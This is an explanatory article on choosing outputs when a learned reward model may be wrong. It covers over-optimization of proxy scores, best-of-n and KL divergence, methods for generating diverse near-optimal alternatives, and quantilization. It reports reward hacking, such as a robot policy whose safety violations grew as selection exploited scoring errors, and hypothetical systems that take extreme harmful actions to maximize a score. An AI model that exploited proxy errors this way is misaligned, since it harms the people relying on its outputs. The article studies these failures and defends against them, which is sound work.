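# Diverse near-optimal candidates and quantilization as hedges against a wrong reward model

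## Choosing an answer when the score is a learned stand-in

Quantilization and the use of diverse near-optimal candidates are two methods for choosing an AI system's output when the score that ranks the outputs may be wrong. Usually a generator, most often a language model, proposes many possible answers to a request, and a second program scores each one. A rule then picks the answer that a user reads or the motion that a robot carries out. People care about an answer's *true value*, which is how good it is by their own standard. The system cannot compute true value, so it uses the score as a stand-in, called a *proxy score*.

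Picking the answer with the highest score works well when the proxy score matches true value, and often tolerably when the two roughly agree. But an answer can score high because it is good or because the score is wrong, and a search for high scores finds both kinds. How much this matters depends on what the errors look like and how hard the system searches.

### How a reward model learns its score

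Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful explanation or a tactful letter, but people can say which of two letters is better, and they find this easier than writing the ideal letter. Developers therefore train a *reward model*, a neural network that learns from the judgments of people or another AI system to output a proxy score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives the example of a question about who is president of South Africa. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. A training set consists of many such pairs.

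To turn pairs into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. A lead of 1 gives A a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 percent. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change these probabilities. To build the scoring model, engineers take a language model already trained on a large body of text, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

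The comparisons constrain the score only for answers like those that people compared. Elsewhere the network extrapolates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of length: if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn to score length itself, even in answers far longer than any that an annotator read. The selection process also determines which answers the reward model has to score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training data and on the answers of an optimized generator. Stronger optimization produces more answers unlike the labelled ones, so accuracy on the original data is weak evidence of accuracy on the answers the model has to score during selection.

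### Why the highest score selects for error

Suppose that ten answers each have a true value of 7, and that the reward model's errors behave like fair coin flips, adding 1 to a score or subtracting 1. Each score is right on average, since it is equally likely to be 8 or 6. But the highest of the ten scores is 8 unless all ten errors are negative, which happens with probability 1 in 1,024. Taking the maximum therefore biases the winner's score upward, to an average of 7.998, although its true value is still 7.

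In this example the answers were all equally good, so the user ends up with an inaccurate expectation but no worse an answer. When answers differ in quality, a mediocre one can win over a better one because its score happens to be too high. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare this to drafting basketball players on height alone. The tall team will probably play better than a random one, but less well than its height would predict. They call this regressional error and statisticians call it the optimizer's curse, but we will call it "noise" here.

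Ordinary noise is a mild problem. If true value and error are independent and both normally distributed, an answer's expected true advantage is its apparent advantage multiplied by Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error)). With equal variances, half of any lead in score is real on average. Expected true value still rises with the score, so the top scorer remains the best choice. Someone who knows how the noise is distributed can sometimes do better. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, true value has a variance of 1 and the noise adds or subtracts exactly 10. The score then nearly always shows whether the 10 was added or subtracted, so a statistician can correct for it. The correction is only as good as the assumptions about the noise, and good assumptions are hard to come by for a neural network.

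With extremal error, the proxy score tracks true value well among ordinary answers, but the highest scores occur only where it no longer does. Suppose answers of 50 to 300 words do improve with length, but the generator can also produce a useless 5,000-word answer that outscores all the others. Scoring that answer again would not help, because the error would be the same each time. A cautious trial might not reveal the problem either because, as Demski and Garrabrant stress, weak optimization may never reach the answers for which the score stops tracking true value.

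Maximizing a score that omits something people care about can cause a similar failure, though it does not always do harm. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example where true value is x + y (happiness plus beauty, say), but the proxy counts only x. Limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. Maximizing the proxy from x = y = 3 leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, which lowers true value from 6 to about 4.25. Starting from x = y = 2 leads to the same point but raises true value from 4 to about 4.25. The damage depends on the starting point and on how far the neglected feature can fall.

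The line between noise and extremal error is also blurry, because some noise can overwhelm the signal among the top scores. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses bounded true values with independent errors added. With normal errors, harder selection keeps improving the chosen answer. With Laplace errors, whose large values are somewhat more common, improvement levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, where enormous mistakes are rare but not negligible, an extreme score eventually carries no information, and the winner is on average no better than a random draw. The winner can be worse than a random draw, even under normal errors, if the errors vary most among the bad answers. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also finds that score and true value can become negatively correlated among the top scores when the errors follow a power law with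 a thicker tail than true value has.

### Best-of-n and KL divergence

The simplest way to select by score is *best-of-n*. The system draws n answers from the *base distribution*, the distribution of the generator's answers before any selection, and returns the one with the highest proxy score. With n = 1 there is no selection, and raising n makes selection stronger.

If an answer outscores a fraction u of the base distribution, best-of-n multiplies its probability by n·u^(n−1), ignoring ties. This factor, called the *density ratio*, never exceeds n. Gui and colleagues point out that at n = 64, about half of all winners come from the top 1 percent of the base distribution. A reward model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well best-of-n will work with it.

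Researchers usually express the strength of selection as a *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio, taken over the answers that come out after selection:

KL = average of log(probability after selection / base probability)

The KL divergence is zero if selection changes nothing. For best-of-n, it is the average of log n + (n − 1)·log u over the winning answers, where u is the fraction of answers in the original distribution that score below the winner. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With natural logarithms, this is 0.64 for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, so the divergence grows far more slowly than the number of samples. Because it is an average, it can stay small even when selection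 makes a few rare answers far more likely.

### The rise and fall of true value

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested how optimizing a language model's answers against a learned proxy affects their true value. Measuring true value with human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of those labels. They then optimized the language model's answers against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the generator's weights so that high-scoring answers become more frequent. Throughout, they recorded the gold score, which is the true value by definition in this setup.

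The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. This is *over-optimization*. For best-of-n the gold score followed a simple curve,

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL,

in which α sets the early gain and β the eventual damage. By elementary algebra the curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero when d has doubled, which is at four times the KL divergence. The team proposed the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it held. Larger proxies and more training data softened the fall, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. Adding a penalty on KL divergence to the reinforcement learning acted much like stopping early and gave no measurably better gold score at a given divergence. Normal noise alone cannot make true value fall, and the team put the decline down mainly to extremal error.

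Their models belong to the GPT-3 generation, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and best-of-n up to n = 8,192. They wanted to know how much selection a given amount of data can support. In their theoretical model, the gain in true value over the base distribution is at most

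σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true value, K the KL divergence that the system may spend, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further selection has no more information to draw on. The measurements fit: the peak gold score grew in line with the square root of log M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 and raises that square root by about 40 percent. A plain logarithm fits the smallest proxies almost equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the slowness. More labels do buy more room for selection, at a steeply rising price. Both experiments also leave out any gap between the labels that people give and what they actually want, since a model supplied the labels.

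A given system may never reach the point where further selection lowers true value. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a result that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. But Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n can get worse with larger n only if expected true value falls somewhere as the score rank rises. On answers from real language models to tasks with checkable solutions, they found such failures to be rare and confined to writing code. Much of that evidence comes from pools of 32 answers per prompt, so it can't show what happens at n = 1,000. More encouragingly, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that a reward calibrated on the answers of four other models underestimated the true accuracy of the model in training by 0.04 to 0.06 through all 100 steps, though this was a short run on questions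 with an answer key.

An average improvement can also hide cases where more candidates make results worse. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot policy propose motions in simulation and deliberately put errors into the program that scored them. Over all 60 test cases, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe task completion from 43.8 to 47.0 percent, compared with 49.8 percent for an error-free scorer. In one group of human-safety tasks, which the team picked because it showed the effect clearly, the rate fell from 82 to 70 percent between 30 and 75 candidates. With noise in the predicted positions of objects, the number of decisions in which a motion scored as safe but broke a safety constraint grew from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75, because more candidates gave more chances to find a scoring mistake.

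### A margin in score and a share of probability

If the top score is suspect, one can choose from a set of high-scoring answers instead. Two definitions of this set are easily confused. The *near-optimal set* contains every answer whose proxy score is within a stated margin of the best score. The *top-quantile set* contains the highest-scoring answers that together hold a stated fraction q of the base distribution's probability.

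For example, a generator might produce answers scoring 80 or more a tenth of the time. Nearly all of these score between 80 and 90, but one outlier scores 100 and appears once in a million draws. With a margin of 5, the near-optimal set contains only the outlier. With q = 0.1, the top-quantile set contains every answer that scores 80 or more, and sampling from it in proportion to base probability returns the outlier once in 100,000 draws. An exhaustive search for the maximum returns it every time. If the outlier's score is an error, the near-optimal set provides no hedge because it contains no other answer.

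The near-optimal set can also be larger than the top-quantile set. If half of the generator's outputs score within 5 points of the best, the near-optimal set holds half the probability. A top-quantile set with q = 0.01 holds only 1%, all of it inside the near-optimal set, and the score differences that separate it from the rest of that set may be just noise.

Stretching the score scale at the top changes which answers fall within a fixed margin of the best score, but not which answers are in the top quantile, since that depends only on rank. Switching to a generator that produces the same answers with different frequencies changes the top-quantile set but not the set within the margin. For a Bradley–Terry reward model, the margin can be read as a preference probability. If an answer scores 0.1 below the best one, the model predicts that people would prefer the best one 52.5 percent of the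 time, which is close to indifference.

Three approaches have been proposed. The first is to search the near-optimal set for several answers that differ from one another and give them to a *selector*, a person or a second evaluator who may notice what the score doesn't capture. The second, quantilization, draws one answer at random from the top-quantile set in proportion to base probability, so that no answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. The third keeps a single winner and either limits how hard the system selects or corrects the score. One such correction is *pessimism*, which lowers the score of answers on which the reward model is uncertain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-n.

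## The case for offering several good answers that differ

Engineers who planned land use and water systems worked with proxy scores decades before anyone trained a reward model. They gave a program the cost of each possible decision and a list of constraints, and it returned the cheapest plan that met the constraints. Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, argued that the program should instead return a few plans that all score well but differ greatly, so that people who know about issues the model omits can choose among them. A planning model omits important issues because they are qualitative, because nobody has thought of them, or because the decision makers have kept them private. Many plans score almost the same on the issues the model includes but call for drastically different decisions, and some of these plans may be far better than others on the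 omitted issues.

The argument still relies on the proxy score to keep bad plans off the list. Offering several plans gives up a little of that score for the chance of a large gain in something it doesn't measure. van de Laar (2025), in *Dominance-Aware Generation of Near-Optimal Alternatives in Energy System Models*, imagines a cheapest plan that spends €10 million on renewable energy and €10 million on fossil fuels. A plan that spends €15 million on renewables and €6 million on fossil fuels costs 5 percent more, but may be much easier to defend politically. Offering a choice would gain nothing if the plans near the top all had the same political prospects. Brill and colleagues claim only that better plans *may* exist near the top, and finding out how often they do would take field evidence.

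Planners cannot always fix a model by adding the missing issues to it. In *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems*, Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981) point out that some objectives can't be put into numbers, and that existing multi-objective methods can discard the best plan. These methods keep a plan only if no other plan does better on every objective in the model. Suppose a model counts only cost and noise. Plan P costs 100 and has a noise level of 50, while plan Q costs 102 and has a noise level of 51. A multi-objective method discards Q because it is worse on both counts, even if Q is the only plan that spares an old wood. A search among near-optimal plans can keep Q.

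Planners may not be able to list everything the model lacks. Hopkins, Brill and Wong (1981), in *Generating Alternative Solutions for Dynamic Programming Models of Water Resources Problems*, argue that people can apply knowledge missing from the model only when they see alternatives that differ in a way they recognize. For example, a planner may not think to mention that children shouldn't have to cross a highway to get to school until they see it on a map. The ten best-scoring plans may not help, since they can all be minor variations on one plan. Hopkins and colleagues also want the set of alternatives to be small, because a person can compare only a few plans.

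### Hop-Skip-Jump

Brill and colleagues called their method for finding such plans Hop-Skip-Jump. It applies to models in which a plan is a list of *decision variables*, such as the number of hectares of housing on each site. Low cost takes the place of a high proxy score. Chang and colleagues give the steps:

1. Find the cheapest plan. Call its cost c*.
2. Choose an acceptable extra cost, a. This sets a cost limit of T = c* + a.
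3. List every decision variable that is above zero in any plan found so far. Among the plans that satisfy the original constraints and cost no more than T, find the one in which the listed variables have the smallest sum.
4. Add this plan to the collection, and repeat step 3 until no new plan appears or there are enough.

The cost limit keeps every plan near-optimal. Step 3 makes the plans differ by minimizing reliance on what earlier plans used, so the program has to meet the constraints in some other way.

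Suppose a town needs 100 hectares of housing and has four sites with room for 50 hectares each. Building costs 10 per hectare in the north, 10.5 in the east, 11 in the south and 11.5 in the west. The cheapest plan fills the north and east for 1,025. If the town accepts 10 percent of extra cost, the limit is 1,127.5. The program then minimizes the total hectares in the north and east, and it can reduce them to zero by filling the south and west for 1,125. If the cost model omitted a flood risk in the north, a councillor who knows of it now has a plan that avoids it. With only 5 percent of extra cost, the limit is 1,076.25 and the program's plan still puts 32.5 hectares in the north.

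Brill and colleagues worked on a larger problem, using a land-use model from a regional planning commission. The model had several objectives, so they set a target for each. The resulting plans met the targets but had drastically different patterns of land use, which the team compared by eye and with simple measures. Chang and colleagues mention an earlier test on a hypothetical land-use problem, in which the plans also differed on an issue that the model left out. These tests show that the method can find very different plans that score well, but not that planners preferred any of the alternatives to the original.

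Hop-Skip-Jump can also stop favouring new plans. In the town example, all four sites are on the list by the third round. Their hectares add up to 100 in every plan, so all the plans within the cost limit tie. The method therefore doesn't favour building in the north and west, which would cost 1,075 and share only half its housing with either earlier plan. In the version that van de Laar describes, the list holds only the variables of the latest plan, so the third round would return to the north and east.

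The method can even get stuck on its first step. In one of van de Laar's examples, the goal is to minimize x + y, where x + 3y and 3x + y must both be at least 1. The best solution is x = y = 0.25. Both variables are above zero, so Hop-Skip-Jump minimizes x + y again and returns the same point. If x + y may exceed its minimum by 10 percent, however, x can range from 0.225 to 0.325, and minimizing x alone would have found the lower end. Several later methods minimize or maximize a random selection of variables, and Chang and colleagues had already tried maximizing the sum of a random group. Random directions avoid getting stuck this way, but they don't guarantee even coverage of the near-optimal set.

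Alternatives can differ without being useful, as when a program with money to spare builds more of everything. Van de Laar treats an alternative as relevant only if no other is better on every variable, which in his energy model means needing less of each investment. A method he designed to find relevant alternatives produced more of them than the older methods did.

### Constrained enumeration

Hop-Skip-Jump pushes plans apart but sets no minimum distance between them. Constrained enumeration sets one by requiring each new answer to differ from every earlier answer on at least k decisions. A solver finds the best answer, then repeatedly finds the best remaining answer that meets this requirement and scores within the margin, until none is left.

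Pyomo's *Generating Alternative (Near-)Optimal Solutions*, part of the manual for a Python optimization package, gives a small example. Five projects cost 10, 9, 2, 1 and 1, and the budget is 12. Each project's score equals its cost. Four combinations of projects reach the maximum score of 12, and another four score 11.

| Plan | Score | Decisions that differ from plan AC |
|---|---|---|
| AC | 12 | 0 |
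| ADE | 12 | 3 |
| BCD | 12 | 3 |
| BCE | 12 | 3 |
| AD | 11 | 2 |
| AE | 11 | 2 |
| BC | 11 | 2 |
| BDE | 11 | 5 |

Each project is a yes/no decision. Let x_A be 1 if a plan includes project A and 0 if it doesn't, and so on for the others. After finding plan AC, the solver adds the constraint

(1 − x_A) + x_B + (1 − x_C) + x_D + x_E ≥ k,

whose left side counts the decisions on which a new plan differs from AC.

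With a margin of 0 and k = 3, the solver can add ADE and then BCD, which differs from AC on three decisions and from ADE on four. The run then ends with three plans, because BCE differs from BCD only on D and E. With k = 4, a run that starts from AC ends with AC alone. ADE and BCD are far enough apart from each other, but each differs from AC on only three decisions. Raising the margin to 1 while keeping k = 4 lets the solver add BDE, which scores one point lower than AC and reverses every decision in it. No third plan can join these two, because any plan that differs from AC on four or more decisions differs from BDE on at most one.

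Once the solver has proved that no other plan fits, every near-optimal plan it left out must be close to one it found. Here, each of the other six plans is within two decisions of AC or BDE.

*Extracting Alternative Solutions from Benders Decomposition* (Viens, Hart and Ferris, 2025) reviews what current software can do. Gurobi and CPLEX, two commercial solvers, can collect a pool of alternative solutions, but according to their manuals they have difficulties with problems that mix yes/no decisions and continuous quantities. Pyomo, which also works with free solvers, uses the constraint above with k = 1. This rules out only exact repeats, so given enough time Pyomo can list every near-optimal answer to a yes/no problem. Another setting looks for the answer that differs from the earlier ones on as many decisions as possible.

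Viens and colleagues extend this to *Benders decomposition*, a standard technique for problems too large to solve in one piece. It separates decisions that people must make now from those they can make later, and replaces the later cost with an estimate that never exceeds the true one. Each round tightens the estimate until the solver has found the best plan. Because the estimate never overstates the later cost, a search using it finds every plan for the present whose true cost is within the cost limit. It also finds some plans whose true cost is over the limit, which a final check removes by computing the real later cost. A proxy score whose only fault is that it leaves out a hidden cost works in the same way. Hidden costs are never negative, so every answer with a true value of at least 70 also scores at least 70, along with some answers whose true value is lower.

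For some kinds of model, requiring a set number of differences takes a lot of computation. Hopkins and colleagues worked with dynamic programming, which solves a problem as a chain of smaller ones, such as choosing each link of a shortest path. To find the best path with three links changed, their program would have to ban every group of three links in turn and solve the problem again each time. A path of 20 links has 1,140 groups of three and 184,756 groups of ten. They preferred to add a penalty for each link that an earlier path had used, which means solving the problem only once per alternative. In their small example, with the penalty equal to the highest link cost, three successive alternatives had costs of 8, 11 and 8. A penalty discourages similarity but doesn't limit the loss of score, so a planner has to check the loss afterwards and perhaps try another penalty.

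### Choosing a set that is spread out

A fixed margin can exclude a very different answer that scores just below the cutoff. Trapp and Konrad, in *Finding Diverse Optima and Near-Optima to Binary Integer Programs*, avoid a cutoff by looking for the answer with the highest ratio of difference gained to score lost. They first divide each quantity by its largest possible value so that the units don't matter.

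Solvers can't easily maximize a ratio, so Trapp and Konrad use Dinkelbach's algorithm, which turns the task into a series of ordinary problems. Suppose three alternatives differ from the best answer on 3, 8 and 10 decisions, and lose 1, 2 and 5 points. Starting with a guessed ratio of 2, the solver maximizes difference − 2 × loss. The results are 1, 4 and 0, so it picks the alternative with 8 differences, whose ratio is 4. It then maximizes difference − 4 × loss, which gives −1, 0 and −10. A maximum of zero means no alternative has a ratio above 4, so the search stops. In Trapp and Konrad's tests, the algorithm took between two and three rounds on average.

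To find more answers, the program bans those it already has and measures difference from all of them, using either the average or the smallest difference. The average can fail to penalize near-copies. In the project example, any plan differs from AC and BDE on five decisions in total, so its average difference is 2.5 whether it nearly copies one of them or lies between them. The choice of measure had little effect in Trapp and Konrad's tests. They asked for ten answers to each of 72 standard yes/no problems and got all ten for 29 problems under both measures. With either measure, two answers to the same problem differed on about 7 percent of decisions on average.

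More than half of the alternatives in these full sets tied with the best score, and roughly a tenth were more than 1 percent worse. Many of these problems therefore have more than one answer with the best score. But the ratio also favours ties, because losing no score makes it enormous. In the project example, ranking by the ratio would put ADE, which differs from AC on three decisions at no loss, above BDE, which reverses all five for a loss of one point. Someone who worries about what the score omits might well prefer BDE.

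Another approach is to collect many near-optimal answers first and then choose the most varied few. Danna and Woodruff did this with answers within 1 percent of the best, and Trapp and Konrad compare their own results with theirs. On seven problems, the exact search for the subset hadn't finished after ten days, but approximate methods found more varied sets than Trapp and Konrad did.

Choosing answers that are as different as possible is hard in general. Suppose we want ten answers whose closest pair is as far apart as possible. Imagine the answers are guests at a party, with a distance of 1 between people who know each other and 2 between strangers. Finding ten answers that are all 2 apart then means finding ten guests who are all strangers to each other. This is the independent set problem, which is NP-hard, and no known method solves every large case quickly.

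A greedy rule does reasonably well, though. It starts with any answer and keeps adding the one farthest from its nearest neighbour in the set. The closest pair will be at least half as far apart as in the best set of the same size, as long as a detour through a third answer is never shorter than the direct distance. If the members of the best set are all at least 10 apart, two of them can't both be less than 5 from the same chosen answer, because they would then be less than 10 from each other. So while the greedy set is still smaller than the best set, at least one member of the best set is 5 or more from everything chosen so far, and the rule adds that answer or one at least as far away. No quick method can guarantee more than half unless the party problem also has a quick solution, since such a method would have to find the ten strangers whenever they exist.

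### How much a selector can still lose

A selector that chooses from a candidate set instead of from all possible answers can lose only a limited amount of true value if two assumptions hold. The proxy score must always be within h points of true value, and true value must change by at most L points per unit of distance between answers.

Suppose each score is within h = 5 of the answer's true value, and the top score is 80. The top scorer's true value is then at least 75. The truly best answer is at least as good, so its true value is also at least 75 and its score is at least 70. In general, the truly best answer scores within 2h of the top, so a margin of 2h, which is 10 here, is sure to include it.

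Suppose we add near-optimal answers to a candidate set, keeping every two candidates at least a distance d apart, until no more fit. Every near-optimal answer, including the truly best one, is then less than d from some candidate. With L = 2 and d = 3, the candidate near the best answer has a true value at most L × d = 6 points lower, so a selector who always recognizes the most valuable candidate loses at most 6 points.

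Returning only the top scorer already limits the loss to 2h = 10 points, because its true value is at least 75 here and the truly best answer is worth at most 85. The candidate set lowers this worst-case loss to 6 points. If L × d were 10 or more, the set wouldn't lower it at all.

The margin can be narrower than 2h if the candidate set includes the top scorer. With a margin of 4, the truly best answer is excluded if it scores below 76. Its true value would then be below 81, while the top scorer's is at least 75, so a selector who chose the top scorer would lose less than 6. In general, a margin of m limits the loss to the larger of L × d and 2h − m. A margin of 4 therefore gives the same guarantee as a margin of 10, with fewer answers to cover.

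The bound h must hold for every answer the generator could produce. A single outlier like the useless 5,000-word answer can raise the cutoff and push the good answers out of the near-optimal set. An error that is the same for every answer does no harm, since only differences between scores matter.

The bound also has to cover everything the score omits. If the score's only error is to miss flaws that lower an answer's true value by up to 10 points, a margin of 10 is still enough, because an answer with a true value of at least 70 can't score below 70. If those flaws can lower the true value by 40 points, the margin has to be 40, which may include most of the answers. This complicates Brill and colleagues' argument, because when the omitted issues matter more, a selector can gain more from having a choice, but the margin also has to be wider.

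The bound L requires a distance that tracks what people care about. Moving one hectare of housing usually changes little, unless the town's drinking water comes from a spring on that hectare. Adding the word "not" to a piece of advice can reverse it, so L is very large if distance is the number of changed words. Chang and colleagues met a milder form of this problem when planning the locations and capacities of wastewater plants. Before they had seen any alternatives, they found it hard to decide how to weigh a change of location against a change of capacity. A distance that measured the right things would keep L small, but defining one requires already knowing a good deal about what the score is missing.

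The guarantee also depends on the set being complete. An exact solver can prove that no further answer fits, but drawing more samples from a language model can't, even if they are all near-copies of earlier ones. Whether a language model can supply really different answers is a separate problem. Finally, few selectors are perfect, and one who misjudges each candidate's true value by up to 1 point can lose another 2 points, for the same reason that an error of h in the score can cause a loss of 2h.

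### Why the number of candidates explodes

Suppose n yes/no decisions can each go either way, in any combination, without taking the score outside the margin. Then there are 2^n near-optimal answers. With d = 3, a candidate covers itself, the n answers that differ from it on one decision, and the n(n − 1)/2 answers that differ on two. Dividing the number of answers by the number each candidate covers gives a lower bound on the number of candidates needed to cover them all.

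| Free decisions | Near-optimal answers | Answers covered by one candidate | Fewest candidates possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 | 19 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 211 | 4,970 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 466 | about 2.3 million |

Accepting a larger distance reduces the number of candidates needed but makes the guarantee too weak to be useful. With 20 free decisions and d = 10, the minimum falls to three candidates, but the selector could then lose up to L × d = 20 points, twice the worst case for the top scorer alone. Continuous quantities also require many candidates, because each additional independent direction multiplies the number of regions to cover. Van de Laar reports that even mapping the outer boundary of the near-optimal set becomes impractical above about ten dimensions.

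Hopkins and colleagues envisioned sets of about six alternatives. With d = 3, six candidates are too few once there are eight free decisions. A short list can still be useful in a larger problem, but it needs another justification, such as a good chance that one of the answers suits the person choosing.

### The best set when preferences are uncertain

A recommender system doesn't know how much a user values each option (the user's utility), but it can assign probabilities to different possibilities. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) defines the best set of a given size as the one from which the user's own pick has the highest expected utility. This definition doesn't use any measure of distance between options.

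Suppose there is a 60 percent chance a user wants a brief answer and a 40 percent chance they want detail. The system has two nearly identical brief answers and one detailed one.

| Answer | Value if the user wants brevity | Value if the user wants detail | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief 1 | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Brief 2 | 9.5 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Detailed | 1 | 9 | 4.2 |

The two answers with the highest expected values are both brief. Brief 2 is never better than Brief 1, so offering both is worth 6.8, the same as offering Brief 1 alone. Offering Brief 1 and the detailed answer is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6. The detailed answer has the lowest expected value, but it belongs in the best pair because it is good exactly when Brief 1 is bad.

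Offering different answers helps here only because the user's preference is uncertain. Adding the detailed answer to Brief 1 gains 2.8 points when the chance that the user wants detail is 40 percent, but it would gain only 0.35 points at 5 percent and nothing if the user certainly wanted brevity. There is also no gain from differences that don't affect any possible user's utility, however large they are by some other measure.

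Viappiani and Boutilier show that finding the best set is a *submodular* problem: the value of adding a given answer shrinks or stays the same as the set grows, because other answers may already serve the same users. Greedy selection is therefore a reasonable shortcut. It starts with the best single answer, then repeatedly adds the one that most raises the expected value of the user's pick.

In submodular problems, the greedy method always reaches at least 63 percent of the best possible value. Suppose that the best set of three is worth 9 points more than the current set. Adding all three of its members to the current set must gain at least 9 points, and by submodularity their separate gains must sum to at least as much. So at least one of them gains 3 points or more. The greedy method adds whichever member gains the most, so each step closes at least a third of the remaining gap, and after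 three steps at most (2/3)³, or 30 percent, of the original gap is left. For larger sets this share rises towards 1/e, or 37 percent, which gives the 63 percent bound.

That percentage depends on which value counts as zero. If every answer is worth between 90 and 100 points, any answer reaches 63 percent of the best value. The bound is more useful when applied to the gain over the first answer. After the greedy method chooses that answer, its later picks add at least 63 percent of the most that the same number of picks could have added.

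Offering the best set is also a good way to learn about the user. Viappiani and Boutilier prove, under very general assumptions, that the set with the highest expected value for the user is also the most useful multiple-choice question to ask before the next recommendation. A user who picks the detailed answer, for example, gives the system strong evidence that they want detail. In the subtitle of their 2011 summary, *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, they say there is no trade-off between exploration and exploitation, meaning the system can learn without giving up a good recommendation. Their 2010 paper also gives worst-case guarantees for users who sometimes pick the wrong option.

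All of this depends on the list of possible utilities. If none of them accounts for flooding, avoiding the flood-prone site in the north has no expected benefit, so the system won't offer a plan on that basis. Hop-Skip-Jump would still offer a plan that avoids the site, because it varies the decisions without using a list of utilities. It can therefore also fill a short list with plans that differ only in ways nobody cares about.

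## The case for quantilization

Quantilization chooses the final answer at random, while offering several candidates helps only if a selector notices what the score missed. Its guarantee assumes that answers from the base distribution, before any selection, do little harm on average. The limit on a selector's loss instead requires a limit on the error of every answer the generator could produce.

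Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented quantilization in 2016 at the AAAI workshop *AI, Ethics, and Society*. MIRI's *New paper* illustrates what the method should prevent with a program that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. An older remedy, *satisficing*, accepts any action that is good enough. But the most extreme action is usually good enough too, and so is building a second program that maximizes. Satisficing leaves open which acceptable action the program takes, while quantilization chooses one by a random draw based on the base distribution, which might, for instance, weight actions by how likely a person is to take them.

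### The rule and its guarantee

A q-quantilizer draws one answer from the top-quantile set in proportion to base probability. If the lowest-scoring answer in the set straddles the cutoff, only the part of its probability above the cutoff counts. With four possible answers and q = 0.1, the result looks like this:

| Answer | Proxy score | Base probability | Probability after quantilizing | Density ratio |
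|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |
| B | 90 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 10 |
| C | 80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| D | 60 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The average score rises from 65.6 to 86. With q = 1, the rule is the same as sampling from the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it approaches always returning the best-scoring answer the generator can produce.

The main theorem concerns hidden cost, the harm that the proxy score leaves out. Write B(a) for the base probability of answer a, Q(a) for its probability after quantilizing, and c(a) for its hidden cost. Then

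Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q for every answer a, and therefore

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ B(a)·c(a).

The first line holds because quantilizing multiplies an answer's probability by exactly 1/q if the answer is entirely above the cutoff, by less if it straddles the cutoff, and by zero otherwise. The second line follows from multiplying the first by c(a), which is never negative, and summing over all answers. The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution for a 0.1-quantilizer, and at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

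The proof doesn't use the proxy score, so the limit would hold even if a saboteur ranked the most harmful answers first. The quality of the ranking determines only how much true value the quantilizer gains, not the limit on its expected cost. Suppose answer A in the table has a hidden cost of 200 points and the others have none. The base distribution's expected hidden cost is 0.01 × 200 = 2. The quantilizer's is 0.10 × 200 = 20, exactly ten times as much, and its expected true value is 86 − 20 = 66. That is slightly better than the base distribution's 63.6 and far better than the −100 of a rule that always returns A. If D were the harmful answer instead, the quantilizer would never incur the cost.

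The same bound limits the probability of any kind of disaster, since one can set the cost to 1 for disastrous answers and 0 for the rest. MIRI gives the example of a system meant to reduce cancer rates, which it could do by increasing the rate of some other deadly illness. If people would choose such a plan one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer that imitates them chooses it at most one time in 10,000, however high its score.

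The expected harm reaches its upper bound only if all the harm comes from answers fully inside the top-quantile set. If harm is equally common at every score, selection doesn't increase it. The designer usually doesn't know which case applies, but the bound holds in both.

### Why a more concentrated rule has a worse guarantee

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score of any rule whose expected hidden cost is guaranteed to be at most 1/q times the base distribution's, whatever the hidden costs are.

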